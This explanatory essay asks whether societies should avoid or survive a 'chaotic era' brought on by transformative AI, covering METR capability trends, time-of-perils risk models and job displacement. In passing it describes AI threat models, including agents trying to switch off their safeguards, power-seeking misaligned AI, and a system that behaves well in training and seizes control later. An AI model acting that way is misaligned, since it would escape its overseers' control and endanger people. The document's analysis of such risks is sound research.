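# Chaotic eras and transformative AI: whether to avoid a period of high instability or survive it

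## What is meant by a chaotic era

"Chaotic era" is an informal name for a period in which change happens faster than institutions can adapt, outcomes are hard to predict and several serious failures are possible at once. Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) expect very capable systems to cause such a period, perhaps within a few years. If they are right, the practical question is whether to put effort into avoiding the period or getting through it. The two aims compete for the same money and political attention. They can also conflict, because a government that puts everything into prevention may have no reserves if prevention fails, while a government that trusts its reserves may not try very hard at prevention.

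### The phrase and its origin

The term "chaotic era" comes from *The Three-Body Problem*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese science-fiction writer Liu Cixin, and is not a technical term in history, political science or AI research. Much of the plot concerns a planet with three suns. While the planet orbits one sun steadily, it has regular days and seasons, and its inhabitants call this a Stable Era. When the other suns pull it out of that orbit, a Chaotic Era begins, with lethal heat or cold and unpredictable sunrises. The inhabitants can neither predict nor prevent these periods, but they can dry out their bodies and store them until someone soaks them again in better times. Many civilisations still perish, and the survivors eventually give up on forecasting and send a fleet towards Earth.

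The story includes both surviving and escaping: the planet's inhabitants dry out to survive chaotic eras and send a fleet to escape them. The analogy with AI is incomplete because nobody on that planet causes the chaotic eras, whereas people build AI and could in principle build it later, differently or not at all. Avoidance is worth discussing only because of that difference.

### Three marks, tried on three cases

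The first mark of a chaotic era is that change happens faster than institutions can adapt. An institution needs time to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. Change is too fast when the problem has altered substantially before the response arrives.

The second feature is poor predictability. Informed people disagree widely about what will happen and when, and learning more does not reduce their disagreement.

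The third mark is coupling, which means that one failure makes others more likely or weakens the response to them. Suppose two disasters each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If the first disaster raises the chance of the second to 50%, the chance of both is 5%, five times as high, even if the overall chance of each is still 10%.

Europe from the summer of 1914 to the early 1920s has all three marks of a chaotic era. Mobilisation plans depended on railway timetables and left diplomats days to settle what had once taken them months. Many of the people who went to war in August expected it to be short. The failures then made one another worse. The war helped to bring revolution to Russia, troop movements spread the influenza of 1918, and four empires were gone by 1922.

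The number of transistors on a computer chip, by contrast, grew quickly but in an orderly way, although the later social effects of computing were less orderly. For roughly four decades from the 1970s, manufacturers doubled that number about every two years, which compounds to roughly a millionfold increase. Everyone in the industry knew the trend, companies planned their factories around shared roadmaps, and a delay at one plant did not make a disaster elsewhere more likely. Rapid change is therefore a reason to look for a chaotic era, but it does not prove that one exists.

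The end of 2026 is the doubtful case. In *AI #195*, the newsletter writer Zvi described a further rise that November in what he called cyber incidents. Most came with assurances that the cause was not a cyberattack but AI overloading a system or a rushed security patch crashing it. Zvi reported in *AI #197* that three US government bodies issued a joint statement in early December on advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. He added that the situation was not yet clear.

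The first mark fits reasonably well, since organisations normally plan a change of encryption over years. The second fits in part. The third fits poorly, because several breakdowns can share a similar cause without one causing the next. Zvi also argues for one side of the debate, that AI is moving dangerously fast, and a list of one week's troubles would look alarming in most weeks. No agreed threshold separates a strained period from a chaotic one, and people living through a period have difficulty judging which it is.

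### Chaos in the mathematical sense

Chaos has an exact meaning in mathematics, and the novel's title alludes to it. Three bodies that attract one another obey simple, fully known laws, yet two almost identical starting positions can lead to quite different paths. In such a system a small initial error δ₀ grows roughly as δ(t) = δ₀·e^(λt), where λ is the rate at which neighbouring paths separate. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, at about the time T = (1/λ)·ln(Δ/δ₀). Because T depends on the logarithm of the initial error, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days if errors double every day.

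AI Impacts points out that even an arbitrarily intelligent forecaster could not reliably make some predictions about a chaotic system from slightly uncertain data. Other predictions about the same system may still be possible, such as predictions about the statistics of its motion.

A chaotic era in the social sense differs from mathematical chaos. Weather is mathematically chaotic even in the calmest centuries, and people manage because they know the climate. A society can become unpredictable for reasons that have little to do with tiny errors, such as new actors appearing, old rules no longer applying, or companies and governments hiding what they know. Nobody has shown that world politics follows an equation with a λ in it, but the distinction between a forecast and a range still applies. An engineer can build for floods without knowing the year of the next one, and the case for preparing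 to survive an unstable period assumes that people can prepare for it in the same way.

### The AI terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition is based on effects, a system could meet it and still be worse than people at many things. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. People disagree about how much time would separate the two, and *Catastrophe through Chaos* describes a scenario with no further major hurdles between them.

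An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A chaotic era need not end in either. Tens of millions of people were killed in the years after 1914, but the species did not come near extinction. The worry about AI is that a future chaotic era might make possible some failures from which humanity could not recover.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that do the same in turn, is the main reason to expect the change to be sudden. Whether it has already begun depends on how strictly one defines the term. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 account of AI use inside the company, defines it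 more loosely as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. Recursive self-improvement is under way by OpenAI's definition but not by the stricter one, since people still direct the research.

### How fast AI was moving in late 2026

The best-known gauge comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "time horizon" by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and the AI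 usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, on a set that now included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon grows a little more than threefold per year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

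That is probably a sharp acceleration over the whole period, but the latest step is less certain. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, within the range of 107 to 161 days that METR gave in January for the trend since 2023. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

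A second measurement comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to The Indian Express, they estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power spent on making a model, and they attributed most of the speed-up by October 2026 to AI. Outsiders cannot check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also disclosed that much of this evidence allowed several interpretations.

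These figures come mainly from tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. Models do less well on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

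The writer Ramez Naam takes this objection furthest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own research to calculate that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same success rate are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

A thirty-three-fold gap is about five doublings, which at METR's pace would mean a delay of a year and a half if real work improved as fast as benchmark work. Naam disputes that it does, because in his analysis the gap widened between June and October 2026. If he is right, the delay could be much longer. But the real-world figures are rising too. OpenAI estimated that its agents, models that carry out work on their own, completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March.

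Even if discounted, these numbers give reason for concern about the first mark of a chaotic era. Suppose a law takes two years to draft and pass. If the METR trend held, the length of tasks that models can handle would double six or seven times in that period, so when the law came into force, models could handle tasks about a hundred times as long as those its drafters had in mind. If the doublings were half as frequent, the tasks would still be about ten times as long.

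The second mark, poor predictability, shows in how differently informed people read the same evidence. Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), collected warnings from the autumn. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expected an "intelligence explosion", a runaway form of recursive self-improvement, in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that some evidence, read naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also called for much more and better evidence. Mother Jones called the six-month warning an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes, most of whom expected the extreme risks to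 be a few years off, and noted that many of their premises remain hotly contested. The range of views, from next May to never, is a sign of poor predictability, but it is not evidence that the earliest forecasts are right.

### Four answers

People who take the prospect seriously have proposed four broad courses:

- **Slow or stop.** Developers and governments hold back the most capable AI until safety work and institutions have caught up, or do not build it at all.
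- **Cross quickly.** If the danger lies in the passage from one stable condition to another, the world should spend as little time as possible in between.
- **Concentrate power.** A single authority, or a very small group of them, becomes strong enough to suppress the rivalries and the dangerous projects that keep the period unstable.
- **Survive.** Societies assume that some of the shocks will come, and put their effort into absorbing them, keeping vital functions going and recovering.

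The first three are ways of avoiding the period or cutting it short, while the fourth accepts it. The first already has supporters inside the industry. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to improve their models more slowly (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, according to The Indian Express, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, then the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed.

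A country can combine some of these courses, for example by slowing development while it builds up reserves. Others, such as slowing and hurrying, exclude each other. The choice depends heavily on how long the instability would last if nobody intervened. Stockpiles and emergency powers may carry a society through five bad years, but are unlikely to carry it through two hundred. Hurrying through the instability makes sense only if it would eventually end, as writers who speak of a "time of perils" assume.

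## How long the danger lasts: the time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined that on many planets an intelligent species might discover science, soon acquire the power to destroy itself, and then either agree on limits or perish. A time of perils is a limited period of unusually high existential risk, after which the risk falls. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly called the present the "hinge of history". Anyone who believes in a time of perils has to defend both the claim that risk is high now and the claim that it will later be low. Writers on the subject have said much more about why risk is high than about why it should fall.

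The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the fullest account in *The Precipice* (2020). He dates the period from the first atomic bomb, when threats from human activity overtook threats from nature, and he attributes the danger to humanity's power growing much faster than its wisdom. He thinks that if humanity doesn't protect itself within the next few centuries, it will probably lose its future.

Other writers date the start of the period later. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a period that begins abruptly at some future date, though it acknowledges that the danger might rise gradually instead. A chaotic era caused by AI could be a short and especially dangerous part of Ord's longer period. It could also be chaotic without threatening human extinction, in which case it would not be a time of perils.

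### State risk and transition risk

The length of a dangerous period matters more for some kinds of risk than for others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from transition risk. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. Transition risk, also called step risk, comes from moving from one condition to another, and the world incurs it once. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives asteroids as an example of state risk, since an impact is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 unless someone learns to deflect them. Because state risk grows with time, there is reason to end it soon. Transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or to wait, because a slow transition may be safer or more dangerous than a quick one.

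One formula covers both. Let h(t) be the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. Let T be the length of the period and q the transition risk. The chance of getting through is

P = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt) × (1 − q).

The exponential comes from multiplying the chances of surviving each short interval. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% a year and the period ends with a transition that carries a 10% risk. The chance of getting through is about 86% if the period lasts five years, 74% if it lasts 20 and 12% if it lasts 200. The transition risk is the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from state risk.

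A chaotic era would contain both kinds of risk. Rival powers on alert, widely available tools for making pathogens and constant attacks on computer networks are dangerous for as long as they last. Handing real power to a superintelligent system for the first time is dangerous mainly because its developers may have misjudged it and may not get a second chance. Models of when to launch superintelligence are largely about the tradeoff between these two kinds of risk.

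State risk may also get worse as the period goes on. In one version of the economic model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. If AI makes consumption grow exponentially, the hazard rate rises linearly. If it starts from zero, the accumulated hazard grows with the square of time, so a period twice as long carries four times as much. Nobody has measured this assumed relationship between consumption and hazard, but it shows how risk could keep rising even as the world grows richer.

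The survival formula probably underestimates the danger of a chaotic era, because it treats the transition risk, q, as fixed when a high state risk can raise it. For example, a government that fears an imminent war may switch on a system that it would otherwise have tested for another year. Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview that perhaps a tenth of the coming century's existential risk would disappear if people could rule out great-power war. Much of that tenth presumably comes from war making other dangers worse.

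### Thorstad's argument

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that a higher risk of extinction mostly does not make reducing that risk more valuable, although it seems obvious that it would. His pessimistic case is a 20% risk per century, which is close to Ord's estimate of one in six for the next hundred years and to the median of 19% that participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave for extinction by 2100. All of these numbers are informed guesses.

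He begins with a simple model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value, every century carries the same risk r, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is then (1 − r)^i, and the expected future is worth

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r centuries.

At a risk of 20%, that is four centuries. At 0.1% it is 999.

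Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f·r. Surviving it is worth 1/r centuries on average, this century plus the (1 − r)/r expected after it. The cut is therefore worth f·r × 1/r = f centuries, whatever the value of r. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it started at 20% or at 2%, because a higher risk means that the cut raises the chance of survival by more, but also that the expected future is proportionally shorter.

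Half a century of all human life is still very valuable. Cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 18% would save, in expectation, about 160 million of the people alive today. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worthwhile for their sake alone. He disputes the stronger claim that such work is astronomically more valuable than, for example, reducing poverty.

He then tries to rescue that claim by relaxing the assumptions. Suppose the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times the present one. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth half a present century if the risk per century is 20%, and 50 present centuries if it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of the number, the figures are 4.5 and 49,950. Growth therefore adds far more value for optimists about risk than for pessimists. Without growth, even an action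 that cut the risk by 10% in every century for ever would be worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk per century is 20%.

A time of perils does better. Let the risk be r for N centuries and then fall to a lower level s. The expected future is worth

[1 − (1 − r)^N] × (1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × (1 − s)/s centuries.

If a risk of 20% per century falls to 0.1% after two centuries, humanity has a 64% chance of reaching safety, and the expected future is worth about 641 centuries, compared with four if the risk never falls. If the risk falls only after 20 centuries, the chance is about 1.2% and the expected future is worth about 15 centuries. The table also gives, in centuries, Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in this century's risk.

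| Centuries at 20% risk | Chance of surviving them | Expected future, if risk then falls to 0.1% | Value of a 10% cut, if risk falls to 1% | … to 0.1% | … to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 641 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 33% | 330 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 | 11% | 111 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 15 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 | 0.001% | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Surviving the period therefore has vast value only if the period is short and the calm after it is very safe. For AI, the first condition is easier to meet, since few people who expect a chaotic era from AI think it will last for many centuries. An era of a few decades falls in the N = 1 row of such a table, where a 10% cut would be worth about 20 centuries if the later risk were 0.1%, but only about two if it were 1%.

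The calm after the time of perils would have to be extremely safe to last as long as some writers imagine. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects to calculations that assume people can reduce the cumulative risk over the whole future, when they can at best affect the risk in the centuries near them. Humanity would need a constant risk of about two in a million per century to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving a billion years. Ord's estimate of the present risk is about 90,000 times as high.

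### Reasons to expect the danger to fall

Thorstad thinks a suitable time of perils is unlikely, and he rejects three arguments for it. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that neither explains how wisdom would grow quickly enough or cut risk by a large enough factor. For example, a politically united world would have 20 times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, but less than seven times as many as India or China, which each have more than 15%. Thorstad thinks the pessimist needs a much larger change than even twentyfold.

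The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more detailed mechanism. In his model, consumption raises existential risk and work on safety lowers it. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they move labour into safety, and the risk rises for a while before falling towards zero. Thorstad calls this probably the best argument for a time of perils. He objects that engineered pathogens and AI are dangerous because of technology, not consumption, and that safety research can create dangers of its own. For example, a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. The model also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally, although each country would prefer that others pay for safety that everyone shares. This objection seems especially strong for AI, because the developers who would have to spend more on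 safety are racing one another.

Settling other planets would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at one in 10,000, a tiny share of his estimate of total existential risk. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would be very unlikely to spare a settlement on Mars.

The researcher Carl Shulman is more hopeful. In a 2022 comment that the forum entry *Time of perils* reproduces, he wrote that the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He gave seven reasons:

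- Wealth and technology will protect people against natural disasters.
- Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation will stop dangerous pathogens.
- Advanced technology will carry neutral countries through a nuclear winter.
- Local production will let industry regrow after a disruption.
- Settlements in space will survive disasters elsewhere.
- Aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably acts as people intend, will block misaligned AI.
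- Advanced technology will make policies permanent, for example through AI police that enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction.

Most of these are predictions that defence will beat attack, and nobody knows whether it will. Shulman adds to the last one that the world is likely to keep changing until it settles into some stable condition. This points to a weakness in Thorstad's table, which fixes the length of the danger in advance even though nobody knows it. Suppose that each dangerous century brings a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance of lasting safety. If catastrophe never struck, safety would take about 20 centuries to arrive on average, and humanity has only a 1.2% chance of surviving a fixed wait of that length. If the date is uncertain, the chance that safety comes before catastrophe is 5/(5 + 20), or 20%, because safety sometimes comes early. The stable condition could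 still be a bad one, such as a worldwide dictatorship.

The later risk could also keep falling without ever reaching zero. *What is existential security*, a forum post that mostly excerpts *The Precipice*, includes a calculation by Ord. At a steady 1% per century, humanity would last about 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, because 1% + 0.9% + 0.81% and so on never adds up to more than 10%. Thorstad's model excludes this possibility by holding the later risk constant. Ord thinks a steady decline may be easier than it sounds, since institutions built now could reduce risk in many later centuries, and the supply of dangerous new technologies may eventually run out.

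Another reply is that risk per century may be the wrong measure. If most of the danger comes from transitions, it does not recur. If there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence this century and a 40% chance that doing so ends in catastrophe, the risk for the century is 20%, as in Thorstad's example. But once the transition has succeeded, later centuries do not face that risk again. *State vs. step risk* argues that most existential risk comes from transitions, because most of it is human-made and human-made risks tend to arise that way, with AI perhaps the clearest case.

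But the fact that a danger is human-made is a weak reason to think it will end with the transition. Physicists built nuclear weapons in a few years, and the danger has now lasted for more than 80. If AI makes lethal pathogens easy to design, they will still be easy to design after the chaotic era ends. Bostrom generalises this worry in his "vulnerable world hypothesis". The reply works badly for misuse, but fairly well for the danger of losing control of the first superintelligence, provided that success with the first makes later ones safe.

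### Aligned AI as the way out

Thorstad deliberately left out one argument for a time of perils, which is that AI will end the danger. A sufficiently capable aligned AI might detect pathogens, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a misaligned rival. On this view, the chaotic era that AI causes would be short.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined this argument in a 2023 report by David Bernard. He focused on a strong version, which holds that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly more valuable than anything else. He broke it into 18 premises in four groups and called the list provisional.

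| What the argument needs | Premises |
|---|---|
| Existential risk is high now | 1. AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable. 2. There are strong incentives to deploy it. 3. Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI. 4. Some misaligned AI is deployed and seeks power. 5. Some power-seeking systems permanently disempower humanity. 6. Other risks are substantial but do not guarantee extinction before aligned AI arrives. |
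| Aligned AI makes risk very low | 7. It can solve the other existential risks. 8. It also eliminates the risk from misaligned AI. 9. It stays aligned indefinitely. 10. No bad actor ever controls an AI that simply follows its developers' aims. 11. There are no unknown dangers that people and AI fail to foresee. |
| The future is large and good | 12. Aligned AI produces a great deal of value. 13. Human lives, or those of humanity's descendants, are good. 14. Animal lives are not too bad. 15. Digital minds matter morally and their lives are not too bad. 16. Humanity does not meet aliens. |
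| Morality gives that future great weight | 17. The value of separate lives adds up. 18. Future lives are not heavily discounted. |

If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the whole argument would have a 0.00038% chance of holding. At 75% each, the figure is 0.56%. Bernard thinks a low credence is reasonable, but he warns that this arithmetic is only an illustration, because the premises are correlated and some may be unnecessary. For example, an AI able to solve the other existential risks could probably deal with misaligned AI too. The result is also very sensitive to the inputs, rising to 40% if each premise has a 95% chance.

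Premises 12 to 18 are about how much the future is worth and don't affect whether the danger will end. Premises 1 and 2 look much more plausible than they did in 2023, now that companies are deploying agents that finish tasks lasting many hours. Premises 4 and 5 are still disputed, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the leading arguments for existential risk from AI also weaken the case for putting the far future ahead of problems such as poverty.

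The weakest premises are 9, 10 and 11. Each requires that something never go wrong, and no institution or machine has a long enough record to support that. An aligned AI would have to resist tampering, and its successors would have to keep its aims through every redesign. Premise 10 is hard to guarantee because an AI that follows its developers' aims will serve bad aims as readily as good ones, and a small group able to keep it from everyone else would hold enormous power. Premise 11 is almost unbelievable as stated, since nobody can list dangers nobody has thought of.

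Ord's series suggests a more modest version of all three, in which failures remain possible but become rarer quickly enough to keep the total risk small. This version is easier to believe, but it is still a prediction about institutions and machines that do not exist.

Some supporters of the argument would answer that the time of perils does not have to be probable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that two centuries at 20% risk will give way to a risk of one in a million per century. If that happened, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 16,000 centuries in Thorstad's model, so the 1% chance alone makes the cut worth about 160. Bernard replies that this reasoning requires letting small probabilities of enormous value decide what to do. The estimate also depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-million figure, which no one can measure. If the later risk were 0.1% per century,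 the same 1% chance would be worth about a sixth of a century. Because the estimate can change a thousandfold with a guess about later risk, it is a poor basis for dividing a budget between preventing a chaotic era and preparing for one.

In premise 6, pandemics, wars and other threats are background risks that humanity must survive until aligned AI arrives. But if AI makes those threats worse before then, the period could be very dangerous even if nobody ever loses control of an AI system.

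## How AI could destabilise many things at once

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. His *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) describes one way AI could bring on a chaotic era. In this scenario, several dangers become serious at about the same time, people under pressure make decisions that seem reasonable to them, and one of the dangers ends in an irreversible catastrophe that no single actor caused. Hobbhahn considers this the typical way for AI to go badly, though he also finds it plausible that AI goes very well.

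### The argument in *Catastrophe through Chaos*

The scenario begins with AI that is aligned well enough to be useful. Companies train their models to behave acceptably in most situations, monitor them and block some bad actions. Small accidents happen regularly, and some agents try to switch off their safeguards. The benefits still outweigh the harm, so companies keep deploying new models. But nobody has a method that would reliably align a superintelligence.

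Hobbhahn puts the interval between transformative AI and superintelligence at six months to three years. At least three developers are within six months of one another when it starts, and they copy each other's advances within months. Each knows how much the first to finish would gain, so none stops. Governments have weak laws and no detailed plan, and it is unclear whether companies or the military are in charge. Five dangers then grow together:

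- war between countries over AI;
- misuse by one country or group, for example to create a pandemic;
- a company too powerful for any government to control;
- a country strong enough to dominate all others;
- an AI system that nobody controls.

Some of these premises matter much more than others, and the length of the interval matters most. If superintelligence arrived in a day, its builder or the system itself would settle the outcome before rivals could react, whereas legislatures would have time to learn if it took 30 years. The premise that governments are unprepared is also essential, because a prepared government might contain the first failure or stop the race.

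Partial alignment matters less than Hobbhahn's emphasis on it suggests. If models behaved much worse, companies could not sell them and would have little to race for. But if superintelligence were easy to align, only the last of the five dangers would go away, since an aligned system can still serve a warlike government or an ambitious company. The lack of a clear leader also matters less. A company years ahead would have time to pause and test, but it would also be closer to having too much power. Other details, such as when robots become useful, could change without affecting the conclusion.

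The five dangers grow together because they share a cause, the general ability of AI. Suppose this ability raises the chance of each from 2% to 10%. If they are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one happens rises from about 10% to 41%. A society that could cope with any one of them might still fail because it has to watch all five.

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* objects that most such stories are far too specific to be probable. Forecasters do better when they start from how often similar events have happened. To illustrate with invented numbers, if four essential premises are independent and each has a 70% chance of being true, there is only a 24% chance that all four are true, and a 41% chance of disaster falls to about 10%. Each added premise makes the scenario less likely, while each added disaster at the end makes it more likely, because any one of the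 five is enough.

Events up to late 2026 support some of the premises. Hobbhahn assumed that AI would reliably do eight-hour machine-learning tasks in 2026. Models have passed eight hours on METR's measure, which requires a 50% success rate, but not on OpenAI's real research tasks. He also thought it extremely unlikely that any company would pause voluntarily. Dario Amodei's call for slower development, which several rivals backed, is some evidence against this.

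### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues, without relying on a particular story, that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this pace, it compresses the years from 1925 to 2025 into one decade. The Manhattan Project then takes three months, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his response.

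Their estimate rests on a standard model from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α · S^λ · A^(−β).

S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. λ is set at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, and β is set at 2.4 because the easiest discoveries come first. For technology to start growing ten times as fast immediately, research effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep up that pace as discoveries get harder, effort must then grow by 40% a year instead of the usual 4%, which multiplies it by about 29 over a decade. In total, research effort must therefore increase a little over 600-fold.

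MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply far more than that. In their conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold a year in the decade after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in total. In their aggressive case, it grows 25-fold a year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but growth in the conservative case is still a thousand times larger.

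The apparently enormous margin depends on the form of the model. In a footnote, they try a version in which extra researchers eventually have nothing useful to do until experiments finish. Multiplying research effort by ten million then raises growth to 19.6% a year, when about 15% would be enough. They concede that the case is no longer clear if discoveries also get harder. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, provided that nobody agrees to slow down. That judgment seems fair, but the factor of a thousand seems to overstate the strength of the argument.

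Faster progress is a problem because people and institutions don't speed up with it; if everything sped up equally, history would merely run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century of normal progress during which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They note that even in the emergency of 2020, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

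Research would speed up unevenly too. Mathematics and computer science should move fastest because they need few physical experiments, while drug trials would lag. The warning about encryption in December 2026 fits this pattern, since a mathematical advance can arrive long before organisations can act on it. The same unevenness can hold back the benefits of AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European approval, and he expects a large number of AI-designed drugs to overwhelm the process. Harmful uses of AI need no approval, so they could arrive years before the cures.

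MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling would noticeably change how well the future goes. They list ten.

| Challenge | An example |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | A system behaves well in training and seizes control later |
| Destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens, or a lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth |
| Concentration of power | An automated army frees a dictator from needing human supporters |
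| Lock-in of values | A regime staffs itself for ever with copies of one loyal AI |
| AI agents and digital minds | Nobody knows who is liable for an agent, or whether it can suffer |
| Space | The first country to mine asteroids outgrows all the others |
| Competitive pressure | The countries that take most risks grow fastest |
| Damage to public reasoning | Anyone can produce expert arguments for any falsehood |
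| Abundance | Great wealth appears but reaches only a few people |
| Unknown unknowns | A discovery overturns the plans made for everything else |

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that aligned superintelligence could deal with some of these problems, such as advanced nanotechnology, which would probably come late. But a group could use weaker AI to seize a government before superintelligence exists, and would then control the superintelligence as well. Some agreements are also possible only in advance. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share.

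Some dangers on the list could arise within months, while questions such as who owns the stars could wait if people agreed to leave them alone. A few of these problems at once would be enough to cause a chaotic era. Job losses, confusion about what is true, and failures that spread between systems seem likely to come early and make the others harder to handle.

### Job loss faster than retraining

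In *The messy middle* (2026), Molly Kinder describes a long period between today's mostly intact labour market and a world in which machines can do nearly all work. Kinder, who studies AI and employment at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks this period could last years or decades. She gives the example of an airport, where she thinks AI and robots could replace some of the baggage handlers, cleaners, cooks and security staff within ten years, but probably not most of them.

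Job losses would come first in work done at a computer, which includes many of the best-paid jobs. A law firm might keep its partners but hire far fewer junior lawyers, because AI can review documents and draft contracts. People who lost such jobs would look for similar ones while those were disappearing too. Some could learn a trade, but there are too few people to train them, and if many did qualify, wages in the trades would fall. In the United States, their unemployment insurance would run out after about six months.

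The speed of job losses matters as much as the total. Kinder estimates that American manufacturing lost about eight million jobs over roughly three decades, or some 270,000 a year. If each worker needed two years to retrain, about 530,000 people would be between careers at any time. If the same number of jobs disappeared in five years, the figure would be 3.2 million, and training programmes, benefit offices and local economies would have to support six times as many people at once.

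Kinder expects a faster political reaction than the one that followed the factory closures. Displaced professionals vote at high rates, know how to organise and often know the people who write the laws. Professionals also pay a large share of taxes and account for much of consumer spending, so their job losses would reduce government revenue just as more people needed help. Job losses could therefore weaken the response to dangers unrelated to work.

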